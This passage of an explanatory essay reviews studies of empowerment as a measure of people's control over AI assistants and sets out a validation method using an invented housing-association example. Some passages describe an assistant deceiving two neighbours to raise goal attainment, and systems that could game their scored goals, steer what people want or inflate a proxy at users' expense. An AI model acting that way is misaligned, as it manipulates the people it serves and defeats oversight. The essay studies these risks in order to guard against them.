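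The score predicted reward in four of the five datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In every dataset, the interface with the highest score also earned the highest reward, though a random choice between two interfaces would be right half the time.

One of the Lunar Lander datasets at first gave a strong negative correlation. The assistant in that game prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, so the commands did little to predict the next state and the empowerment score was low. But a player whose craft stays in the air can still influence where it lands. Reddy and colleagues therefore replaced the next state with the state at the end of the game, up to 1,000 steps later, and the correlation became positive.

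The explanation is plausible, but Reddy and colleagues discovered the problem by looking at the rewards. Someone using the score on a new device without rewards would not have known which of the two opposite rankings to trust. The researchers acknowledge that choosing the time offset requires knowing whether people want to control what happens next or what happens in the end.

A keyboard with scrambled keys reveals another limit. As in Swapped, the influence term stays the same if the user presses keys as before. Reddy and colleagues give this example to explain why they don't rely on influence alone. But adding the other term doesn't solve the problem, as we can see by writing the score in terms of entropies:

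Score = [H(X) − H(X | S)] + [H(X | S) − H(X | S, S′)] = H(X) − H(X | S, S′)

The erratic part of the user's behavior, H(X | S), cancels out. On a keyboard, the letter that appears identifies the key pressed, so H(X | S, S′) is zero and the score equals H(X), the variety of key presses. Suppose the screen shows one of four letters to type, each equally often. A typist with normal keys presses the right one every time, while a typist with scrambled keys can only guess. Both use the four keys equally often, so both score 2 bits. The score falls only if the presses become less varied or harder to infer from what follows.

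Reddy and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which 12 people used a mouse to move a cursor to a target. Software rotated the direction of movement by an unknown angle, then tried other angles and searched for ones with high scores, without access to the targets' locations. In less than 30 minutes, it found angles that worked much better than random ones. The rank correlation between score and reward was 0.87.

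This is the strongest result for people in these studies, and the design is better than a comparison of old recordings because the experimenters assigned some of the interfaces at random. But the interface had only one adjustable number, and many of the data points came from the same 12 people. The software also tended to settle on either no rotation or a 180-degree rotation, which makes the cursor move opposite to the mouse. A reversed mouse resembles Swapped, but the participants could learn to reverse their movements because they saw the result immediately, whereas Ana presses one button a day.

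### Assistants trained to raise empowerment

Researchers can also train an assistant to increase someone's empowerment and see whether the person succeeds more often. *AvE* did this in Lunar Lander. Twenty people each played 50 games with a copilot rewarded partly for empowerment and 50 with one whose reward left empowerment out, in varying order. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001).

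Afterwards, the players rated how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that they had sufficient control over the lander. The average was 4.7 for the empowerment copilot and 3.6 for the other copilot, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions (p = 0.175). Players' comments suggest that the empowerment copilot made the craft steadier but gave them less control over the left and right thrusters. The study therefore gives good evidence that players were more successful with the empowerment copilot, but only weak evidence that they felt more in control.

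The copilot may have made some of the landings without the player's help. In a separate simulation with a pilot who never touched the controls, the best copilots landed 9.7% of the time with the empowerment reward and 5.9% without it. Subtracting these rates from the players' success rates leaves roughly 23 percentage points with the reward and 11 without it. This is only an estimate, because the players used different copilots from those in the simulation, but it suggests that most of the improvement depended on the players.

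The reward was the variance of the final positions in ten simulated flights with random actions, not empowerment in bits. Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. If a craft can end up at either 0 or 10 on a line, equally often, the variance is 25 and perfect control gives 1 bit of empowerment. If it can end up at any whole number from 0 to 10, again equally often, the variance falls to 10, but perfect control gives 3.46 bits. The researchers also relied on the standard to set the weight on this reward, choosing the value that led to the most landings in tests.

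A simpler experiment in *AvE* used a count of distinct reachable states, which is closer to empowerment. Four blocks trapped a simulated person in the center of a grid, and an assistant could move the blocks. With the empowerment assistant, the person always reached her goal, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer her goal, treating every cell in the grid as a possibility, succeeded only half the time because it sometimes put a block on the goal. When it considered only two possible goals, including the right one, it always succeeded, in 2.57 steps on average.

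In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers, Ellis and colleagues replaced the variance with an estimate of effective empowerment. They trained neural networks to distinguish the futures that followed a person's actions from mismatched ones. They then tested assistants in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

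| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | *AvE*'s method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, while *AvE*'s method did far worse than random moves in two of them. An assistant that maximizes a poor substitute for empowerment can therefore do worse than one that acts at random. Myers and colleagues acknowledge they did not test their method with real people, who may behave differently from the simulated partner.

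They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, a person's average reward is at least proportional to the square root of her effective empowerment. Quadrupling her empowerment would then double the average reward she is guaranteed. The proof assumes that possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that she can eventually reach every state, and that she tends to choose actions that serve her goal. In Ana's house, flipping a light would then be as likely a goal as a visit from her sister, and Ana would know how her buttons were wired. These assumptions rule out Lights and Swapped, the two cases in which high empowerment brings no success.

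### Language-model agents

The theorem led to a test on AI agents. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026, first released in 2025) proposed that empowerment could measure an agent's general ability without a hand-written list of tasks. Its method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment from the text of an agent's actions and observations.

The first check of the estimates used two text-based games in which effective empowerment could also be calculated directly. The agent moved around a small grid in one game and moved disks between three rods in the other, Tower of Hanoi. The rank correlations between estimated and calculated values were 0.80 to 0.94. These correlations show that the estimator is accurate, but they don't show whether empowerment tracks success.

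Song and colleagues compared agents' empowerment with the average reward they earned across different goals. They report a strong correlation in games and in more realistic tests of web browsing and tool use. When they made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, the agents' empowerment fell relative to its theoretical maximum, and so did their rewards.

The result supports using empowerment to compare agents whose goals are spread across an environment. It is weaker evidence that empowerment measures control in general. Song and colleagues told the agents which goals to pursue, so much of the variation in their actions came from those goals. Effective empowerment measured this way should be close to goal revelation, which is more strongly linked to success than empowerment is. A better model or an easier game can also raise both empowerment and reward, which makes the two correlate. Each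 agent also acted on its own, so the study did not test cases like Guesser, where an assistant fulfils an agent's wishes while ignoring its actions.

### Programmers and simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to stop where the text became hard to predict, and 14 of 18 people preferred it. They also tested it with another language model acting as the programmer. On difficult coding problems, that model's success rate was on average 192% higher, or nearly triple, with this assistant than with one trained only to imitate earlier text.

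In the study with people, participants worked on a problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. Ellis and colleagues report what the participants preferred, accepted and deleted, but not how often they solved the problem.

| Measure | Empowerment assistant | Comparison assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
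| Average length | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The higher acceptance rate was statistically significant (p = 0.0002). But because the empowerment assistant made fewer suggestions, people accepted about 17 on average, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. It interrupted people less and gave them less to correct, which could explain why they preferred it even if they had no more control. Eleven of the 18 people also found its suggestions more relevant, but that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.240).

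The simulation results may not apply to the assistant that people used, because the simulated assistant had a different stopping rule. By the formula in the paper, it kept completing text only while the estimated probability of the whole completion stayed above about 80%. For the human study, Ellis and colleagues chose a version, after a pilot with other participants, that continued until the probability fell to about 6%. We therefore know how the first setting affected a model's success and how the second affected people's preferences, but not how either affected people's success.

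### Bystanders who lose control

All the studies above consider only the person receiving help. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of their bystander study, found that an assistant trained to empower one person could significantly reduce a bystander's rewards as well as influence. Training it to increase both people's empowerment reduced the harm but lowered the first person's reward.

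The finding about rewards is a comparison with an outside standard, since it shows that a bystander can lose success as well as bits. However, the range of 27% to 96% that Yang and colleagues give in the revised version of the paper uses no such standard. It counts the environments in which this quantity is above zero:

Loss = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

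The reference assistant can, for example, choose its moves at random. Both terms are in bits, so the range shows how often one person's gain comes with another's loss if we already accept empowerment as the measure.

The definition also counts any loss, however small. An assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would have a rate of 50%, so 27% is not alarming by itself, but 96% shows consistent harm. In the simulations, people moved towards goals on a grid with walls and boxes, and got a new goal each time they reached one. The assistant could push or pull boxes, or in some versions move any box from a distance. The rate of loss varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always cause more loss. This suggests the training objective deserves at least as much attention as the layout.

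### Children and adults choosing between machines

Psychologists have asked whether people seek out the kind of control that empowerment measures. In experiments from the 1970s, infants smiled and cooed when their own movements reliably produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) tested older children and adults on machines that separated control from variety.

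When someone dropped a star into a slot, each machine turned it into another star. One machine made a small, medium or large star to match the slot. Another always made the same star, and a third made a star of random size. With three slots, the matching machine gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of empowerment, and the other two give none.

After watching the machines, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults tried to produce new outcomes. When the goal was an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the correct new slot on the matching machine, where chance would give 33%. Yiu and colleagues then asked which machine participants would keep if their job was to make new things.

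| Machine | Empowerment | Achievable set | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size matches slot | 1.58 bits | 3 | 39 | 90 |
| Always the same star | 0 bits | 1 | 25 | 22 |
| Random size | 0 bits | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The paper reports that 66.7% of adults chose the random machine, which is impossible because 75% chose the matching one. The reported test statistics fit 6.67% (8 adults), the figure in the table.

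Most adults and about half of the children chose the machine with the highest empowerment. Adults also chose the fixed machine more often than the random one, although both have zero bits of empowerment. Ranking the machines by the size of the achievable set, with a threshold of 0.9, gives the same order as the adults' choices. This is slight evidence for counting reliable outcomes, but participants were choosing a useful tool and did not say how much control each machine gave them.

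Participants' choices also depended on the purpose. When they were asked which machine they would keep to play with, the share of adults choosing the matching machine fell to 59%, and the children's choices were spread about evenly.

A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, better shows the limits of counting bits. On one machine, the slot determined the star's size while its brightness varied at random. On the other, the slot determined the brightness while the size varied. If we describe the star by both features, each machine gives 1.58 bits. Yet 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the size machine to make things bigger, and 71% and 88% chose the brightness machine to make things brighter. People cared which outcomes they could control, and the number of bits alone could not have predicted their choices.

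### Studies with people in 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have calculated people's empowerment in bits and compared it with a separate standard. The 2026 studies with human participants measured related things, such as how much developers relied on AI tools (Padmakumar and colleagues) and who had shaped the requirements of a task (Kim and colleagues).

*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) asked 153 chatbot users about satisfaction and felt control. Average satisfaction was 4.22 and average felt control was 3.33. The correlation was 0.32, so differences in one accounted for about 10% of the differences in the other. Satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute even for felt control. The survey did not test what users could bring about, so it provides no evidence about their actual control.

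### Two checks from development economics

Development economists have more experience checking measures of personal control against a standard. They use "empowerment" in its everyday sense, often for a woman's ability to make decisions in her household, and don't measure it in bits. Their methods are still useful for designing a validation study.

In a study published in 2023, the economist Seema Jayachandran, with Monica Biradavolu and Jan Cooper, developed a short questionnaire about women's agency, meaning their ability to set goals and act on them. They first interviewed 209 married women in Haryana, India, in depth and scored each woman's agency from what she said. The same women also answered a long list of closed questions, and the researchers used statistical algorithms to select the five that together best predicted the interview scores. An index based on those five questions matched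 the interviews as well as one based on the whole list.

As a standard, the interviews were richer than the questionnaire and did not depend on its wording. But both relied on what the same woman was willing to say, so both could miss a conflict she hid out of fear of her husband. The five questions may also be less accurate elsewhere, because the team chose them to fit the women in this sample.

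In a study published in 2018, Ingvild Almås and colleagues measured women's power through choices about money rather than direct questions. They offered women in poor households in Macedonia a choice between money for themselves and money for their husbands. If a woman would take 300 for herself over 400 for her husband, for example, she was willing to give up at least 100 of the household's money to control the rest. The researchers treated a high willingness to pay as a sign that a woman otherwise had little control.

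The researchers could check this interpretation because a government program had randomly assigned municipalities to offer cash transfers either to mothers or to household heads. Women in municipalities that offered the money to mothers were willing to pay less, as the theory predicted. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between two surveys, because random assignment prevented women who already had more control from selecting themselves into one group.

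However, willingness to pay doesn't always fall as control rises. A woman whose husband takes any money she receives has no reason to pay to receive it, so she may give up as little as a woman who already has full control. To detect this problem, a validation study would need to include people with very little control. Studies of AI assistants would need to include them too, because volunteers who can easily stop using the assistant may all have a good deal of control.

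### How many studies used each standard

The table lists the seven studies that examined empowerment in the information-theoretic sense or a substitute for it.

| Study | Measure | Compared with | Whose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Information between commands and changes | Task reward | People |
| *AvE* | Variance or number of final states | Task success and felt control | People and simulated people |
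| Myers and colleagues | Effective empowerment | Task reward | Simulated people |
| Song and colleagues | Effective empowerment | Average reward across goals | Language-model agents |
| Ellis and colleagues | Predictability of text | Task success and preference | Simulated programmers and people |
| Yang and colleagues | Effective empowerment | Reward and empowerment itself | Simulated people |
| Yiu and colleagues | Controllable variety | Choice of machine | Children and adults |

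Six of the seven studies used some form of task success or reward as the standard. None used reflective endorsement, and none used causal influence or the size of the achievable set as a separate standard. The simulation of random environments by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adds another comparison with success, but again without people.

Only Reddy and colleagues and *AvE* measured real people's success, and only Reddy and colleagues correlated it with a score. *AvE* showed that training a copilot on its substitute for empowerment helped people land, but that doesn't show whether people with higher scores had more control. Most tasks also covered a narrow range of goals, such as landing at a marked site, and none of the studies with people reported corrected success.

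These studies came closest to measuring endorsement by recording the preferences people expressed right after using an assistant. Nobody told them how the assistant might have influenced their choices or asked them again later. *Who's in Charge?* used a standard based on people's values but didn't calculate empowerment in bits, so whether empowerment tracks what people would accept on reflection remains untested.

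## Choosing a standard and running the check

Most existing studies used task success as the standard because the task already had a score. Anyone designing a new check has to choose a standard deliberately, and the choice depends partly on whether "real control" is one thing or several.

### One ground truth or several

The political theorist Steven Lukes holds that someone exercises power over you by affecting you in a way contrary to your interests, but people disagree about what your interests are. According to *Must Radicals be Marxists?* (2009), Lukes accepts that evidence can count for or against a conception of power, but he calls these conceptions "ineradicably evaluative" and "essentially contested". So two researchers could agree on every fact about Ana's house in Guesser and still disagree about whether the assistant has power over her.

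Haugaard (2010), in *Power*, thinks Lukes doesn't go far enough. He treats power as a family resemblance concept, whose varieties overlap but have no single feature in common. These varieties include the power to do things, power over other people, and domination. If control works the same way, influence, success and endorsement could all be kinds of control, and no single measurement could measure them all.

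Psychologists had a similar problem with traits such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explain that researchers sometimes have an accepted criterion for a test. An employer, for example, can compare scores on a test of handling blocks with how well people do the job. Anxiety has no such criterion, so researchers have to test a pattern of predictions. Scores on an anxiety test should rise with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, and with friends' ratings of how tense they are, but not with social class. Construct validity is the degree to which such evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the trait.

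Cronbach and Meehl also explain why the criterion may deserve no more trust than the test. Suppose a psychologist suspects that patients who count the dots in a drawing are compulsively rigid, and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist may have rated one patient as rigid for straightening a desk blotter, which isn't obviously better evidence than counting dots.

A measure can replace the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Thermometers also gave different observers the same reading and revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as consistent melting points, and physicists later explained why they worked. People now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree. They might come to trust empowerment in the same way, but so far researchers have mostly shown that it roughly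 agrees with task scores.

The psychologist Anne Anastasi took the opposite view, that we can validate a test objectively only against a specific criterion. Her position has an advantage, because without a fixed criterion an advocate of empowerment can explain away any bad result by blaming the standard. Cronbach and Meehl admit that when two measures disagree unexpectedly, the correlation alone can't show whether one of the measures or the theory is at fault.

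Goal attainment is the natural choice for a single criterion because it can explain why the other standards matter. Influence over a light matters only if somebody might want the light on. An unused option matters because Ana might later want it, and choosing her own music is itself one of her goals. The proof by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also supports using goal attainment, because it shows that a high success rate guarantees some empowerment, but that a person can have any amount of empowerment and still fail.

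However, Heitzig and Potham, whose own measure is based on goal attainment, describe how an AI system could raise it by deceiving people. For example, Ana and her neighbor both want a green garden, but each leaves the watering to the other. If the assistant falsely tells each that the other has given up, both start watering and both get what they want. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the system when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions. That might work, but it requires measuring people's beliefs as well as their success.

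Goal attainment is therefore a good default but not a complete standard. We can choose a standard without settling what control is, as long as we know what decision the check will inform.

### Several traits measured by several methods

If no criterion is fully trustworthy, agreement between very different methods is the next best evidence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this idea into a study design. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and calculate the correlation between every pair of scores. They then check four things:

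1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree clearly better than chance.
2. They should agree more than scores that share neither a trait nor a method.
3. They should also agree more than scores for different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

The third requirement is hard to meet. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1934 study of schoolchildren that measured courtesy with both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, while classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The ratings mostly reflected something about how children rate each other, not courtesy or honesty.

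A shared model could inflate the apparent accuracy of an empowerment estimate in the same way. Suppose an assistant's model produces both an estimate of empowerment and a forecast of success, and the two correlate at 0.9. If the estimate correlates at only 0.3 with success in real trials, most of the 0.9 comes from the shared model. A researcher who had only the 0.9 correlation would think the measure was excellent.

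Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this design to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Accuracy on BBQ, a common test of social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

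Few if any of these benchmarks had a validated standard, so Desai and colleagues compared each one they examined closely with all the others that claimed to measure the same thing. Researchers could likewise compare empowerment with all four candidate standards. But Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement doesn't always mean poor measurement. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, combines five signs that need not correlate with one another. If control also combines parts that need not correlate, a low correlation between influence and endorsement doesn't mean that either is a poor measure.

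Many AI researchers still skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the concept precisely, measuring its components separately, and controlling for unrelated skills that affect the score.

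The six steps below apply this advice to empowerment, using one invented study as an example throughout. A housing association wants to choose a control panel for the AI assistants in its tenants' homes. A supplier offers a tool that estimates how much empowerment each panel gives tenants, based on a model of the home and logs of ordinary use. If the tool ranks panels correctly, the association can stop running expensive trials with tenants.

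### Step 1: State the use

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, separates a broad background concept from the more precise version that researchers measure. The intended use should determine which precise version of control they measure.

To check whether a tool estimates empowerment correctly, an engineer should use causal influence as the standard, measured by replacing some of people's inputs with random ones. This test exposes errors in the tool's outcome probabilities. The main objection is that a tool can pass even if empowerment is the wrong thing to estimate. This doesn't matter to an engineer who is only checking accuracy, but it means a company shouldn't advertise the result as evidence that its product gives people control.

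Someone comparing interfaces should measure success across randomly assigned goals, corrected for success that would have happened anyway. This standard captures the effects of confusing labels and human mistakes, which often explain why one interface is better than another. But the choice of goals can decide which interface wins. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) recommends asking whether an evaluation covers the whole of a concept or only the part that is easy to measure. A study can also fix its goals and their weights in advance, and report whether other reasonable weights would change the winner.

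An objective that an AI system will maximize needs an endorsement condition for success. Otherwise, the system could gain by steering what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a system maximizing goal attainment can game which goals it is scored on. Telling people how the system influenced them and asking them again later is too slow to repeat at every training step, and a system trained on their answers could learn to win their approval. Developers should therefore use the answers to decide whether to release the system, not to train it.

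A deployed system needs repeated measurement because both the system and its users change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose their log-based lower bound on goal revelation for this purpose. They recommend it only for monitoring, because the measure becomes unreliable if the system is rewarded for scoring well on it.

They also separate two reasons why outcomes may reveal less about people's goals. Suppose goal revelation in Direct falls from 1.8 to 1.35 bits, so that 0.65 of the possible 2 bits are missing. All four buttons may have become less reliable and now work only 67.5% of the time. Or they may work as well as before, but Ana now presses the visit button when she wants a walk, hoping that her sister will come along. In the first case, all 0.65 bits are missing because outcomes don't reliably show which button Ana pressed. In the second, 0.5 of those bits are missing because two of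 her goals now lead to the same press. An auditor would repair the buttons in the first case and ask Ana why she stopped pressing the walk button in the second.

The achievable set is most useful in monitoring, because it reveals the loss of options that people rarely use. Logs alone aren't enough for monitoring, because they look excellent even in a house like Guesser. The auditor still has to replace some inputs at random, so some real requests will fail. People should agree to this beforehand, and the test should exclude anything urgent, such as calls for help.

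The housing association is comparing interfaces, so it chooses corrected success. It uses interviews with tenants to list eight goals, such as letting in a visitor or calling a neighbor, and weights them equally. Only one goal can be reached in each trial.

### Step 2: Measure the standard separately from empowerment

The supplier's tool relies on a model and on logs, so the association uses neither to measure success. Tenants try real panels in a test apartment. They pursue a randomly assigned goal in half of the trials, and a random signal replaces their input in the other half. The staff who record the results and how quickly each panel responds don't know the tool's scores. If those scores correlate more closely with speed than with success, the tool may be measuring how polished a panel is.

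The association also has to decide how many trials to run, because random error weakens correlations. How much it weakens them depends on each score's reliability, the share of its variation that isn't error. If the errors in two scores are independent, then on average:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Random errors make each score vary more, but they don't make the two scores vary together, so the correlation falls. Suppose the tool's estimates have a reliability of 0.9 and the measured success rates have a reliability of 0.6. Even if empowerment and success agreed perfectly, the expected correlation would be only √(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73, so someone who required 0.8 would probably reject the measure.

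The association can estimate the reliability of its own standard. Suppose true corrected success varies between panels with a standard deviation of 0.13 (a variance of 0.0169). At typical success rates, 25 trials of each kind per panel add an error variance of about 0.011, so the reliability is 0.0169/(0.0169 + 0.011), or about 0.6. With 150 trials of each kind, the reliability rises to about 0.9, which also raises the highest correlation the study can expect to find, so the association chooses 150. It would need more trials if each tenant completed many of them.

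Dividing an observed correlation by this limit gives an estimate of the true one. An observed 0.55 with a limit of 0.73 suggests a true correlation of about 0.75. But the correction assumes independent errors. If the association had taken both scores from the supplier's model, shared errors could have raised the correlation, and dividing by the limit would have exaggerated it further. Noise also shrinks rank correlations, but not by exactly this amount.

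### Step 3: Include cases that separate the definitions

Ordinary panels tend to be alike. Most have sensible labels and few useless controls, so almost any measure of control will rank them in a similar order. The association therefore adds three panels to the six it is considering:

- **Shuffled:** panel B with its labels mixed up, so that each button brings about a different goal from the one on its label.
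- **Colors:** panel D with a status light that tenants can also set to any of eight colors, though none of the goals concerns the light.
- **Guessing:** a panel with disconnected buttons, where the assistant does what the tenant usually wants at that time of day.

These correspond to Swapped, Lights and Guesser. The association needs no version of Shaped, because the panels aren't meant to influence what tenants want. A study of an assistant that gives advice would need one, and would also have to measure endorsement.

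| Panel | Empowerment according to the tool | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 bits | 0.74 |
| B | 2.6 bits | 0.78 |
| C | 2.3 bits | 0.66 |
| D | 2.1 bits | 0.55 |
| E | 1.9 bits | 0.60 |
| F | 1.5 bits | 0.41 |
| Shuffled | 2.6 bits | −0.08 |
| Colors | 5.1 bits | 0.54 |
| Guessing | 2.4 bits | 0.00 |

### Step 4: Report the best option and the worst misses

For panels A to F, the tool and the trials order 13 of the 15 pairs the same way, which gives a Kendall's τ of (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. With all nine panels, τ falls to 0.08. Neither number is sufficient, and the lower one depends on how many unusual panels the association chose to add. The association should therefore report the ordinary panels as a group and the added ones individually.

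The association will install only one panel, so the most important measure is how much tenants would lose if it chose the panel the tool ranks first. Among the ordinary panels, the tool ranks A first, but B did best in the trials. The difference in success is 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so A may be just as good. Among all nine, the tool ranks Colors first, but success with Colors is 0.24 lower than with B, well outside the margin of error of about 0.12. A correlation doesn't show this loss. In the simulation of random environments, for example, the measures correlated but often disagreed about the best state.

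The worst misses have two kinds of causes. The tool gives Shuffled the same score as B, although tenants using Shuffled almost never get what they want, and an exact calculation of empowerment would give the same result. The score for Colors is also correct, since eight equally reliable colors add 3 bits to D's 2.1. These two misses reveal limits of empowerment itself or of the chosen description of outcomes. Guessing, however, should have scored zero. The tool used the logs without correcting for the assistant's guesses, so it counted them as an effect of the buttons. Better estimates can fix this error.

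### Step 5: Repeat the check after a system has optimized the measure

All of these panels existed before anyone tried to raise their empowerment. Once a system starts to optimize the score, the earlier agreement may break down, as Goodhart's law predicts. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a mathematical model of how this happens, in which several features of the world, such as happiness and beauty, compete for limited resources. A proxy is a score that leaves some of these features out. In the model, a system that maximizes the proxy reduces every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because those features use resources that could raise the score.

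In Neth's example, true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20. The best result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of about 6.64. A system that maximizes only x raises it to about 4.25 and reduces y to zero, for a total of about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the system started with 3 of each, but a rise from 4 if it started with 2 of each.

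Neth uses the second case to show that optimizing a proxy doesn't have to end in harm, contrary to a common claim. Whether it does depends partly on the starting point and on how far the neglected features can fall. The theorem also concerns only the end of the process, so we can't use it to work out how much optimization is safe. The only way to find out for a particular system is to measure the standard again at several stages.

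Unlike the proxy in this example, empowerment also counts things people don't care about, such as the color of a status light. Neth notes that the theorem doesn't require true value to rise with everything the proxy counts. A system could therefore fill a panel's limited space with useless settings and make its labels less clear.

To test this, the association lets the supplier's software redesign panel D in several rounds, keeping the changes that raise empowerment. After each round, new tenants try the panel.

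| Rounds of redesign | Empowerment | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 bits | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2.6 bits | 0.66 |
| 2 | 3.1 bits | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4.4 bits | 0.62 |
| 4 | 6.0 bits | 0.43 |

The first two rounds make buttons more reliable, which helps tenants. After that, the software can gain more bits by adding settings, and tenants struggle to find the controls they need. If the association had stopped testing after round 2, it would have seen perfect agreement. It should also ask tenants about the redesigned panels, since they may not want some changes that help them reach their goals.

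Heitzig and Potham expect any measure of power to miss something important, so they suggest limiting the damage by optimizing less aggressively. Their system chooses actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. An action that scores 1 bit more than another is 2^β times as likely, where β sets how strongly the system favors higher scores. That makes it twice as likely when β = 1 and 32 times as likely when β = 5. A low β reduces the chance of choosing an action that only seems good, but also the chance of choosing one that is good. Choosing β sensibly requires some idea of how quickly the score diverges from the standard, which repeating the check can show.

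### Step 6: Say beforehand what would count as failure

After seeing the results, the supplier could say that Shuffled was unrealistic, that nobody would add a pointless light, and that a τ of 0.73 is impressive. The association could just as easily find reasons to dismiss a good result. To prevent this, it writes down before the first trial what would count as failure. The tool fails if any of the following happens:

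- The panel it ranks first has a corrected success more than 0.10 below that of the best panel.
- A panel with a corrected success below 0.10 appears among its top four.
- Redesigning a panel to raise its score lowers tenants' success by more than 0.10 from the highest level they had reached.

The limit of 0.10 is a judgment about how much loss tenants should accept, and another association might choose differently. The limit also has to be realistic for the number of trials. With 25 trials of each kind, the margin of error for the difference between two panels would be more than 0.25, so a good tool could easily fail by chance.

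The tool fails on all three counts. Colors ranks first but is 0.24 below the best panel, Shuffled ties for third place, and success falls from 0.71 to 0.43 during the redesign. If the association had tested only panels A to F and required a positive correlation, the tool would have passed.

The tool can still be useful despite this failure. The supplier can lower Colors to 2.1 bits by leaving the status light out of the description of outcomes, and lower Guessing to zero by using replaced inputs instead of ordinary logs. Shuffled will keep its 2.6 bits whatever the supplier does. But a low score would be informative, because empowerment limits how often people can succeed. If there are eight equally likely goals and the assistant doesn't know which one the tenant has, a panel with 1 bit of empowerment can't give tenants a success rate above about 63%. The association could use an accurate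 tool to reject such panels and test only the remaining ones with tenants.

The association can't use the nine original panels to check whether the repaired tool is accurate, because the supplier chose the repairs after seeing where the tool had failed on those panels. Reddy and colleagues had the same problem when they changed their score's time offset after seeing the rewards in Lunar Lander. The association therefore has to test the repaired tool on new panels and write down a new definition of failure before the test begins.
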